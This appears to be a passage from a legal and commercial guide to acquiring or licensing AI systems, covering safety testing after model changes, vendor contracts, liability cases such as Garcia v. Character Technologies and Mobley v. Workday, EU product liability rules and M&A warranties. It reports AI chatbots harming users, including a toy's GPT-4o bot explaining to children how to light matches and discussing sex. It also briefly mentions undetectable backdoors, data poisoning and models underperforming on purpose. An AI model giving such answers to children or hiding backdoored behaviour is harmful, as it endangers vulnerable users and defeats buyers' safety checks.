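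Microsoft also carried out nearly 2,500 of its own pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or almost 50 a week, which few buyers could match. It remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, so Microsoft's safeguards still matter to companies that use OpenAI's models through Azure.

### Apple and Google

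Apple's agreement with Google is harder to assess because the contract is secret. In a joint statement in January 2026, the companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). In June Apple described five models it had built with Google, two that run on Apple's devices and three on servers.

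Some of the servers are in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple still has complete control of the private cloud software on these servers, and that its devices will trust only software Apple has cryptographically approved. This should prevent Google from quietly changing the software. Ordinary buyers of hosted access don't have this protection.

| Safety work | What the companies have announced | What the announcements leave out |
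|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Apple picked Google's technology "after careful evaluation" | Which safety tests Apple ran, and what result it required |
| Training | The models share a common foundation, and Apple lists the broad types of training data | How much of Gemini's training data and test results Apple could inspect |
| Refusals and filters | Apple did further safety training in many languages, added guardrail models and had native speakers help with adversarial tests | Which of Google's safeguards remain, and how often the finished models fail |
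| Changes | Apple approves the private cloud software | Whether Google must repair a defect that began in Gemini |
| Incidents | Outside researchers can inspect the private cloud software for security and privacy | Whether each company must tell the other about harmful answers |

Apple and Google did not disclose financial or technical terms in January. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites press reports that Apple would pay $1 billion a year and that the deal was a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. The contract may well settle everything in the table's last column, but outsiders can't tell, and a smaller company might not get the same terms from Google.

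Apple has publicly taken on much of the safety work that directly affects its users, although it started from another company's technology. A smaller buyer could cheaply copy part of this by having native speakers red-team its product in every language the product supports.

### The FoloToy bear

Kumma was a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had explained how to find and light matches. The bear also talked in depth about sex when researchers prompted it, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

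OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. In a statement quoted by 80 Level, OpenAI said it banned all developers from exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18, and that it monitored compliance and enforced the ban. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit.

The bear soon returned to sale. FoloToy said on its website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. But the news site Futurism found that the bear's online portal listed GPT-5.1 as an option. Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* adds that neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. FoloToy said it had improved its content moderation and child protections after a week-long audit.

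GPT-4o's built-in refusals did not stop the bad answers, but a general-purpose model can't treat every user as a small child, because an adult who asks how to light a match should get an answer. FoloToy knew who its customers were, so it was best placed to write stricter instructions, add filters and test the bear with questions children ask, but whatever it did before launch was not enough.

OpenAI could also have acted sooner. It said it monitored developers, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report. A model provider that sees many conversations that seem to be with children from one account could ask what the product is and who uses it. PIRG's tests can't show how often children heard the answers it reported, because its researchers sometimes raised the subjects themselves.

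The suspension ended FoloToy's access to OpenAI's models, but the bear still ended up with an AI chatbot. Tests of GPT-4o don't show how a Coze chatbot behaves, so FoloToy needed to retest the bear from the beginning. A shop that stocks such a toy should ask the maker which model it uses and require notice before the maker changes the model.

### Changes after signing

Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, advises companies to ask how much notice they will get of a material change and whether they can keep using an old model for a while after the seller replaces it. Walter also recommends a right to leave the contract if a change seriously affects the business. This is one lawyer's advice, and he gives no figures on how many sellers agree to such terms.

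A contract for a fixed version should cover the seller's filters, standing instructions and routing rules as well as the model. The seller should give each combination a version number and tell the buyer when any part of it changes.

Fixed versions eventually retire. Suppose the company with the customer-service agent needs this long to replace its model:

- Choosing a new model: 2 weeks
- Full safety test: 3 weeks
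- Repairs and another test: 5 weeks
- Trial with employees approving the answers: 2 weeks

That adds up to 12 weeks. Anthropic can end its standard agreement on 30 days' notice, which would leave this company almost eight weeks short. The company could negotiate a longer notice period, keep a second model tested and ready, or have enough staff to answer customers without the agent. It shouldn't rely on a written retirement policy alone, because Facchini's audit showed that sellers don't always follow theirs.

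The duty to report incidents can also be one-sided. Anthropic's customers must promptly report a compromised account, but the main terms don't require Anthropic to tell customers when a model has caused serious harm elsewhere. They also give customers no right to audit the model's safety. Documents incorporated into the terms may add some rights, particularly over personal data. A buyer could ask the developer to report, within 24 hours, any serious incident that might affect the buyer's version, and then to explain the cause and share the results of tests on the fix.

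### Which changes need which tests

A workable rule is to test everything a change could affect, and to run the full test if nobody can say what it could affect. The rule for re-approving car parts is similar.

For the customer-service agent, a short test might use 500 conversations, including every past failure and known attack. A targeted test would cover one subject, such as refunds, using the 1,500 conversations described earlier. The full test would use 30,000 conversations, followed by a trial with real customers.

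| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New opening hours or prices in the agent's reference documents | Short test |
| New system instructions or filter settings | Short test, and a targeted test of the subjects affected |
| New tool or higher refund limit | Targeted test with attacks, then a trial in which employees approve each action |
| New country, language or age group | Full test with requests from the new users |
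| Retrained, updated or replacement model | Full test |
| Same model through another cloud company | Short test if the filters and settings match; otherwise the full test |
| Serious incident | Replay of the incident and similar conversations |
| No announced change | 500 fresh conversations every night, and the full test every six months |

The six-month interval matches Microsoft's framework, which reassesses its most advanced models at least that often. Microsoft also runs an assessment when it retrains a model with more than a third of the computing power used to build the original. That threshold is far too high for the agent. Suppose the seller retrains it once on 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and the original model learned from 10 trillion tokens:

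50,000 × 1,000 = 50 million tokens

50 million ÷ 10 trillion = 0.0005%

Microsoft's threshold is meant to catch new abilities that could threaten public safety, such as help with making weapons. Retraining far below that threshold can disable a model's safeguards, so the buyer should test after any retraining.

The nightly test is meant to catch unannounced changes. If the agent's usual rate of serious failures is 1 in 10,000 conversations, two or more in a test of 500 conversations would happen by chance only about once in 800 nights. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 100, this would happen on 96% of nights. The buyer could therefore set the agent to switch off automatically whenever a test has two or more serious failures.

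A smaller deterioration takes longer to notice. At 1 failure in 1,000, the chance of finding two failures on a given night is about 9%, so the alarm would take 11 nights on average to go off. Until then, the agent would cause about 5.5 serious failures a day, costing $110,000 a day. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner, and a limit on refunds would reduce the loss.

### Urgent fixes and stable versions

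Sellers have good reasons to update quickly. If someone publishes a trick that makes a hosted model reveal customers' payment details, a 30-day wait would leave every buyer exposed. The seller can fix a hosted model for all buyers at once, but it can't make a company that holds the weights install the fix. Keeping many old versions running also costs money, and the seller has to fix each one separately.

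But a fix can cause new failures. A filter that blocks instructions for making poison gas might also stop the agent from warning a customer not to mix bleach with another cleaner. Some updates are simply mistakes, like the instruction that apparently led to Grok's antisemitic posts.

The contract can treat urgent fixes differently from ordinary updates. It should define an urgent fix as one that addresses a specific security flaw, legal order or risk of serious harm, so that the seller can't call an update urgent merely because the new model is cheaper to run. The seller could make an urgent fix immediately and tell the buyer the same day what it changed. The buyer would then run its short test and, if the agent did worse, send the affected conversations to employees. For ordinary updates, the seller could run the old and new versions side by side for 90 days.

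### Suspension and exit

A buyer can lose access even if it has done nothing wrong. Anthropic can suspend a customer if serving it would become materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts off something the service needs. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. A buyer with more bargaining power could ask for a warning and a chance to block an offending user before any suspension, except in an emergency.

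Anthropic's customers can't transfer their contracts without its written consent, though Anthropic can transfer its side if it sells the business. A company that buys an agent maker's assets may therefore get the agent's code without the right to use the model it runs on, so it should obtain consent before closing.

Before the buyer depends on the agent, it should keep copies of the agent's system instructions, test cases and conversation logs where the seller can't cut off access. The buyer will need them to test a replacement and investigate old complaints. It should also switch the agent off for an hour on a busy day to see whether its employees can handle the customers without it.

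## Who is liable to people the system harms

Suppose the buyer is a shop, and its customer-service agent tells a shopper to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner. The fumes put her in hospital. The shop's contract with the seller may limit what the seller owes the shop, but the shopper never signed it, so it can't reduce what she can claim from either company. It only affects how the two companies share the cost afterwards.

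A customer harmed by a shop's AI system would probably sue the shop first, because that is the company she dealt with. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

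The shopper could also sue companies she had no contract with. American courts have allowed such claims since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a wooden wheel collapsed and injured the driver. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. New York's highest court held that Buick owed the driver a duty of care, and that buying the wheel from a reputable maker did not excuse Buick from inspecting it. A company that builds someone else's model into its product is in a similar position, so its due diligence file may become evidence of whether it was careful.

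### Which liabilities pass to an acquirer

If the shopper is injured in March and another company acquires the agent's seller in June, whom she can sue depends on the form of the deal. In a merger, the surviving company takes on the seller's liabilities, including claims not yet brought. In a share purchase, the seller remains the same company under a new owner, so she can still sue it. The new owner's investment may lose value, but the owner itself normally isn't liable to her.

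In an asset purchase, the acquirer usually takes on only the liabilities it agrees to take. Someone the system harmed can still sue the seller, but the seller may have paid the proceeds to its shareholders and closed. US courts therefore sometimes hold the acquirer liable anyway, under exceptions that vary by state.

| Exception | When a court may apply it | How it could arise with the agent |
|---|---|---|
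| Assumption of liability | The acquirer agreed to take on the claim, expressly or through its conduct | The contract transfers "all customer claims" |
| De facto merger | The sale is a merger in all but name | The seller's owners receive shares in the acquirer, the managers stay, and the old company closes |
| Mere continuation | The acquirer is essentially the old company under a new name | The founders move the weights and code to another company they own |
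| Fraud | The parties made the deal to escape the seller's debts | After a serious injury, the seller transfers the agent for far less than it is worth |
| Product line | The acquirer keeps selling the same product, and the deal has left injured people without a useful claim against the seller | The acquirer keeps selling the agent under its old name in California or one of the few other states with this rule |

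A bankruptcy court can approve a sale free of most earlier claims, which makes a failed AI company's assets more attractive. A new company bought most of General Motors' business in such a sale in 2009. In 2016, however, a federal appeals court ruled that the sale did not block certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known or should have known about the defect and had not notified the cars' owners. Anyone buying an AI system out of bankruptcy should therefore check that people with known complaints received notice of the sale.

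None of these rules protects an acquirer from claims over its own conduct. If the acquirer keeps selling the agent after closing and the agent injures someone else, that person has a new claim against the acquirer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Google had to defend a lawsuit over a death linked to Character.AI's chatbots, even though it never bought the start-up. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI's app. Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and breach of Florida's consumer protection law.

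The ruling of May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), sets out the history as Garcia alleged it:

- **Before November 2021:** the founders developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies
- **November 2021:** they left Google and formed Character.AI
- **May 2023:** Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing, and received a note that it could convert into shares
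- **February 2024:** Sewell died
- **August 2024:** Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model, rehired the founders and hired other key staff

Garcia claimed that Google was a component maker based on technology it had allegedly supplied to Character.AI. The $2.7 billion deal, which came five months after Sewell's death, instead licensed Character.AI's technology to Google.

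Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The judge said it would not be enough for Character.AI to have used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Character.AI could not have run its product without Google's chips. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with Saturn but had not substantially participated.

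The judge also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. To win, Garcia would have to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. The judge thought that Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew. Google had also tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs, unlike a social network that offers the same services to everyone.

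Under this part of the ruling, if a company's due diligence finds that a start-up's chatbot is harming children and the company then helps to run it, its own report could prove that it knew. Avoiding the investigation is also risky, because a negligence claim can cover dangers that a careful company would have found. It is better to investigate and then make further help conditional on a tested fix.

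The ruling was preliminary. The judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and decided only that they could plausibly support her claims. She did not find that Google had supplied a component or that the app had caused Sewell's death. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

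The founders argued that the Florida court had no authority over them. Garcia argued in reply that Character.AI was their alter ego and that the deal with Google had left behind "a shell of a company". To succeed, she would have had to show that they dominated Character.AI so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. The judge gave her time to gather evidence and allowed the founders to raise their objection again later.

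In January 2026, Garcia, Character.AI, the founders and Google agreed to settle on terms that are not public. The case will therefore not decide whether Google was a component maker, and other courts don't have to follow the preliminary ruling. A company planning a licence-and-hire deal should still list everything it has already given the start-up, including code, computing power and engineering help, because the new licence won't remove any liability arising from that earlier help.

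### Mobley v. Workday

The seller of an AI system may also be liable for decisions customers make with the system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that AI tools from Workday, which sells hiring software, disproportionately rejected people because of race, age or disability. Workday's customers were the employers, and the applicants had no contract with Workday for the screening.

The federal court in Northern California has allowed the applicants to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court did so partly to avoid a loophole in discrimination law. If employers could hand screening to a software company that nobody could sue, rejected applicants might struggle to hold anyone responsible.

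In June 2026 the court let most of the disputed claims continue, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday had argued that California's employment discrimination law should not cover people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. The court disagreed, because the applicants alleged that Workday designed, trained and operated the tools at its California headquarters. It also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under that law only if its customer was. But it dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and removed allegations about Workday's own hiring.

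The age discrimination claims could become the largest part of the case. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can present evidence after the two sides exchange documents. In January 2026 Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice that treats everyone alike but disadvantages older people. Two federal appeals courts agree, according to HR Dive, but the district court hearing Mobley's case rejected that interpretation in 2017. The June ruling did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

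Anyone acquiring a hiring-software company could inherit claims from applicants to hundreds of employers at once. Employers that use the software can be sued too. In their disability claim, the applicants allege that the tools can infer illness from signs such as gaps in employment. A buyer could test for this by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for a one-year gap and checking whether the system scores them differently. Although President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing discrimination law against practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects, applicants can still bring private claims.

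### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It explicitly treats software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's introduction says that an AI system's developer should count as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

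A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or damage to data that they don't use for work at all. The shopper in hospital could bring a claim if the agent was defective. A customer whose refund the agent sent to a stranger would have to rely on other laws, and so would a rejected job applicant.

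A buyer's position depends on what it does with the system.

| What the buyer does | Its likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Builds another company's model into its own product | It is the product's manufacturer. The model's developer can also be liable if the model was defective and made the product defective |
| Presents another company's product as its own by putting its name on it | It is a manufacturer |
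| Brings a non-EU company's product onto the EU market | It is an importer, and is liable alongside the manufacturer |
| Substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it | It counts as the manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the modification did not affect |
| Only uses the seller's agent to answer its own customers | It is probably not a manufacturer, but it may be liable under national law |

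When no other product safety rule defines a substantial modification, the directive uses its own two-part test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one, or increase the risk. Retraining a recipe chatbot to recommend doses of medicine would almost certainly be a substantial modification, while training it on more recipes probably would not.

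A manufacturer that authorises a change keeps the modified product within its control, so a licence that expressly allows a particular kind of retraining could leave the original developer liable for the result. The buyer should ask the developer to list the permitted changes in writing.

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect arose after it put the product on the market. The manufacturer can't use this defence if it still controls the software, as the seller of a hosted agent does, and the defect came from an update or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

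Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. It might help with the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved possible, but not with a defect that the company merely lacked the budget to find. The defence varies by country. Germany is keeping it, with an exception for genetic engineering, while Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

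Injured people will also find it easier to prove their cases. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption, but a buyer without the seller's test records may lack the evidence to do so. The contract should give the buyer access to those records if someone sues.

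If both the buyer and the model's developer are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from either one. No contract term can limit or exclude liability to that person. If the buyer pays, it may be able to recover money from the developer under national law, but it can waive this right by contract if the developer is a small company. People can bring claims up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. An acquirer that buys a company's shares in 2030 could therefore face a claim in 2036 over a product released in 2027.

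The directive covers products that reach the EU market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. EU countries had to pass their own laws by the same date, and many were late. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's draft had still not reached parliament as a government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

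A country's delay in writing an EU directive into national law affects injured people because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a national law does. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but the wording of that law doesn't always allow it. A company selling across the EU gains little from one country's delay, since the same defective agent could injure someone in another, such as Germany.

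The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were still split over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### When the buyer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", normally the company that developed it. These include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. Under Article 25(1), a buyer becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

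- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the contract can divide the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A shop could turn a customer-service agent it bought into a high-risk system without changing the code. If it told the agent to rank job applicants, the agent would become a recruitment tool, and the shop would become its provider. The original seller would normally have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The buyer should therefore check for such a restriction before giving the agent new work.

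For recruitment tools, these duties begin in December 2027. Breaching them could also help a person claiming damages, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

A different test applies to a company that retrains a general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the company takes on the developer's duties for its changes if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Retraining the customer-service agent would use about 0.0005%, far below that level.

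New York's RAISE Act is less clear about acquirers. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have transferred the large developer's duties to a company that received full intellectual property rights to a frontier model. The amended act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This definition excludes companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

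The amended definition, read literally, would not cover a company that bought only the weights and never retrained them. In a share purchase, the acquired company would still have trained the model, so its duties would continue. An acquirer that retrains the model could find it hard to argue that it had not trained one. The definition doesn't settle every case, so a company buying a frontier model's weights should get legal advice before assuming that the duties stay with the seller.

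### Orders to delete a model

An acquirer can lose the model if the seller built it unlawfully. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' photos and videos, as well as some of the photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built with data from its weight-loss app for children. The US government alleged that it had collected the data without proper parental consent. FTC orders often bind a company's successors, so an order to delete a model may still apply after the business is sold.

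European regulators have similar powers. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that a regulator could order a company to erase a model developed through unlawful use of personal data. It also said that a company deploying another developer's model should appropriately assess whether the developer had used personal data lawfully.

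Removing only the unlawful data's influence from a trained model is rarely possible, because training spreads each example's influence across the weights. Suppose a regulator finds that the seller had no right to use the 40,000 customer conversations in Support-Agent's training data. The seller would lose Support-Agent, but it could retrain Base-8B on other conversations. If the unlawful data was in Base-8B's training data, the seller would need a different base model, and its customers might need the full 12 weeks to test and deploy the replacement.

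An acquirer should therefore ask the seller for a copy of the model saved before each doubtful dataset was used in training, and check that each copy works. It should also ask about every open privacy inquiry and deletion request. A company that has only hosted access can inspect less, which is another reason to keep a replacement ready.

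## Warranties: what the seller promises about the system

A buyer that has to delete an acquired model or compensate an injured shopper will want the seller to bear some of the cost. If the seller's warranty turns out to be false, the buyer can claim for the breach without showing that the seller was careless or dishonest. Rite Aid had no such warranty from its first seller, which disclaimed accuracy in the contract.

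### How a warranty works

Suppose a company is acquiring the maker of the customer-service agent, and the buyer's lawyers propose a warranty that the agent has caused no serious incidents since 1 January 2025. Before agreeing, the seller's lawyers have to ask the people who run testing, customer support and security whether they know of any. If they learn that the agent once gave customers' addresses to strangers, the seller can refuse the warranty, give it anyway and risk a claim, or list the incident in a disclosure schedule, the part of the agreement that sets out exceptions.

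Listing an incident in the disclosure schedule is usually safest for the seller, because the buyer then can't bring a warranty claim over it. It also helps the buyer, which learns about the incident in time to demand a repair or a lower price, or to walk away. Knowing this early is often more useful for safety than having a right to sue later.

Hanson, Hahn and colleagues warn in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Considerations in Acquisition Agreements* that a vague exception can undo the warranty. A schedule that said only that the agent "may occasionally give harmful answers" would cover almost any incident. The buyer should insist that the schedule list the version, date, cause and fix for each incident.

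Sellers may also want every document they have shared to count as an exception to the warranties. In 85% of the 2025 UK deals covered by Pinsent Masons' *M&A and PE Market Trends Report 2026* (2026), the buyer agreed to treat the whole data room, the online store of deal documents, as disclosed. A failed safety test recorded in one of thousands of files could then defeat a claim, as long as the seller had disclosed it fairly. A buyer that accepts this term needs to search the data room for every test log.

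A seller can also weaken a warranty by adding the words "to the seller's knowledge". This can mean actual knowledge or constructive knowledge, which includes what a person would have learned by making reasonable inquiries. If a support manager never opened a folder of 40 complaints, the seller might escape liability under an actual knowledge standard but not under a constructive one. According to Goulston & Storrs' *2025 ABA Private Target M&A Deal Points Study* (2026), 90% of deals used constructive knowledge; the American Bar Association (ABA) study examined 139 public agreements from 2024 and early 2025. The buyer should still name the people whose knowledge counts, including the head of testing.

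Warranties expire after a "survival period". In the UK deals, the most common period for private equity buyers was 19 to 24 months, while a third of corporate buyers got 12 months or less. Some US sellers give warranties that end at closing, but Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) reports that, among deals without warranty insurance, the share with no survival period fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. These periods are short for AI, because the EU's Product Liability Directive lets an injured person sue up to ten years after a product's release. Reed Smith recommends longer periods for AI warranties that cover problems likely to emerge slowly.

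To win a claim, the buyer has to prove that the statement was false and that it lost money as a result. Suppose the acquirer paid five times the seller's annual profit, and an undisclosed defect will cost $300,000 a year to manage:

Loss if the cost arises once = $300,000

Loss if it permanently lowers profit = 5 × $300,000 = $1.5 million

To justify the larger figure, the buyer would need evidence that the defect was permanent. An acquirer that now owns the seller's emails and test logs may find that evidence there. A licensee doesn't own those records, so it should get a right to inspect the relevant ones if a dispute arises.

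A warranty that is true at signing may be false by closing if the seller retrains the model in between. Sellers repeated their warranties at closing in 71% of the relevant UK deals in 2025. In 61% of the deals with repeated warranties, the seller could also add new exceptions, so the buyer should keep a right to walk away if one of them is serious. Quarles & Brady lawyers writing for Bloomberg want verification to be a condition of closing because money may not adequately compensate the buyer for a model that becomes unusable.

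### What sellers promise in practice

Standard licences contain few promises about a model's behaviour. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement left customers to judge the output for themselves, and its documentation warranty covered only what the documentation promised. If the documentation states that answers may be wrong, a wrong answer doesn't breach the warranty. A buyer with enough bargaining power could make the seller's test report part of the documentation.

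Many AI sellers don't promise even that much. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack's article for Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI sellers with sellers of software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet. Its data come from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts.

| Promise in the contract | AI sellers | SaaS sellers |
|---|---|---|
| The service will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
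| The seller will comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

The figures date from March 2025, according to State of AI, a website about the industry. Mack describes the AI contracts as a "sampling" from various sellers but doesn't say how many there were or how TermScout chose them. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but 17% may not be the current figure for the whole market.

An acquirer can usually get more. Jenkins (2025), in *Acquisition Agreements*, reproduces a list of warranties from the law firm Wachtell, including that the training data is lawful, that the seller has given a full account of where the business uses AI, that it takes reasonable measures against bias, and that its use of AI has led to no "adverse consequences, claims, or investigations". Mondaq's *Key Representations and Warranties in Tech M&A* adds protection against data poisoning. Reed Smith suggests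 a warranty that the seller has run adversarial tests suited to each system's risks and has fixed or disclosed every material finding. The Quarles & Brady lawyers report that buyers also want warranties that model cards are up to date.

Some of this advice covers ownership much better than safety. The four core topics in Foley Hoag's *M&AI* are legal compliance, intellectual property, data, and continued maintenance. A buyer that asked for warranties only on these topics would have no promise about how the seller tested the system or whom the system had harmed.

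The available counts suggest that AI warranties were rare until recently. Hanson and colleagues found AI-specific definitions or warranties in only 10 of the more than 400 publicly available purchase agreements for software businesses they surveyed. Their article is undated but seems to be from about 2024. In July 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Where AI Deal Terms Are Emerging in M&A Agreements* counted 73 clauses containing the words "artificial intelligence" in deals publicly filed since January, compared with totals in the mid-50s for each of the three previous years. A clause can mention AI without promising anything about it, so that figure is weak evidence about warranties. Jenkins describes a trend towards AI warranties but gives no newer count.

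An agreement without an AI warranty may still cover some AI problems. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Extraordinary transactions* reports that 99% of deals contain a general warranty of compliance with the law. But an agent can give dangerous advice without breaking any law the seller has promised to obey. A broader promise, that the seller has left out nothing that would make its other statements misleading, appeared in 67% of deals in the ABA's 2009 study but only 5% in the latest one. A buyer therefore has to ask specifically about each subject it cares about.

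Sellers may also be growing more cautious about fast-changing technical risks. Fasken reports that the share of deals without a cybersecurity warranty rose from 5% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. Fasken suggests developments in AI may be one reason, and Il Sole 24 Ore suggests buyers may now rely more on technical checks and specialised insurance, but neither has direct evidence.

### Turning "the system is safe" into promises a buyer can test

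A warranty that "the system is safe" would be hard to enforce, because the seller could argue that every system fails sometimes and that this one is safe enough. Narrower warranties would better protect a buyer of the customer-service agent.

| Warranty | What would prove a breach | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| The seller ran every conversation in Schedule 1 on Support-Agent 3.1, with the filters and settings listed there, and Schedule 1 gives every result | Logs showing that the seller tested version 3.0, changed a filter or left out a failure | Failures in conversations unlike those in the test |
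| Schedule 2 lists every serious incident since 1 January 2025 that a customer reported or the seller's staff recorded | One unlisted complaint about a serious incident | Incidents that nobody reported or recorded |
| After reasonable inquiry, the heads of testing, support and security know of no result that contradicts Schedule 1 | An internal test that one of them saw, or would have found by asking | Results that reasonable inquiry would have missed |
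| Schedule 3 lists every model, dataset and software package in Support-Agent 3.1 | An unlisted component in the product | A hidden flaw in a listed component |

The agreement also has to define "serious". It could use the definition the buyer wrote for its own tests.

The buyer needs the third warranty because the first can be true and still mislead. The agent has a 74% chance of passing a test of 3,000 conversations. If the seller runs three such tests, the chance that at least one comes back clean is:

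1 − 0.26³ ≈ 98%

Takata could not honestly have given the third warranty. The seller could describe the clean test accurately in Schedule 1, but under this warranty it would also have to disclose the failures from the other two tests.

The second warranty has a different weakness, since a seller that never looks for incidents has few to list. The buyer can add a warranty about how the seller looks, for example that its staff read 500 conversations a month. The number of failures they find depends heavily on how the seller chooses those conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a serious failure, staff who read 6,000 random conversations a year would expect to see 0.6 serious failures. If these failures occur only in refund conversations, which make up 5% of the total, staff who read 6,000 refund conversations would expect to see 12.

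### Claims for breaches the buyer knew about

Lawyers disagree about whether a buyer should be able to claim for breach of warranty if its own tests revealed serious failures that contradicted the warranty and it signed anyway. They call such a claim "sandbagging". In AI, the same word has an unrelated meaning: a model underperforming on purpose.

Sellers argue that a buyer who knows a warranty is false hasn't been misled and could have negotiated a lower price. Buyers reply that they paid for the promise as well as the business. They see a warranty as a way to allocate risk, and say the seller should remain liable however thoroughly the buyer investigated. If knowing about a problem barred a claim, a buyer could also lose protection by running more safety tests.

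Delaware's law matters most here because so many US companies use it for acquisitions. *Sandbagging the Unsophisticated Seller* (2024) reports that its courts seemed to allow "sandbagging", where a buyer closes the deal knowing that a warranty is false and then claims for the breach, until remarks by the state's Supreme Court in *Eagle Force v. Campbell* cast doubt on this in 2018. In 2022 a judge of the Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, wrote that Delaware "is, or should be, a pro-sandbagging jurisdiction". But the sellers in that case failed to prove that the buyers actually knew of the breach, according to Morris James, a Delaware law firm.

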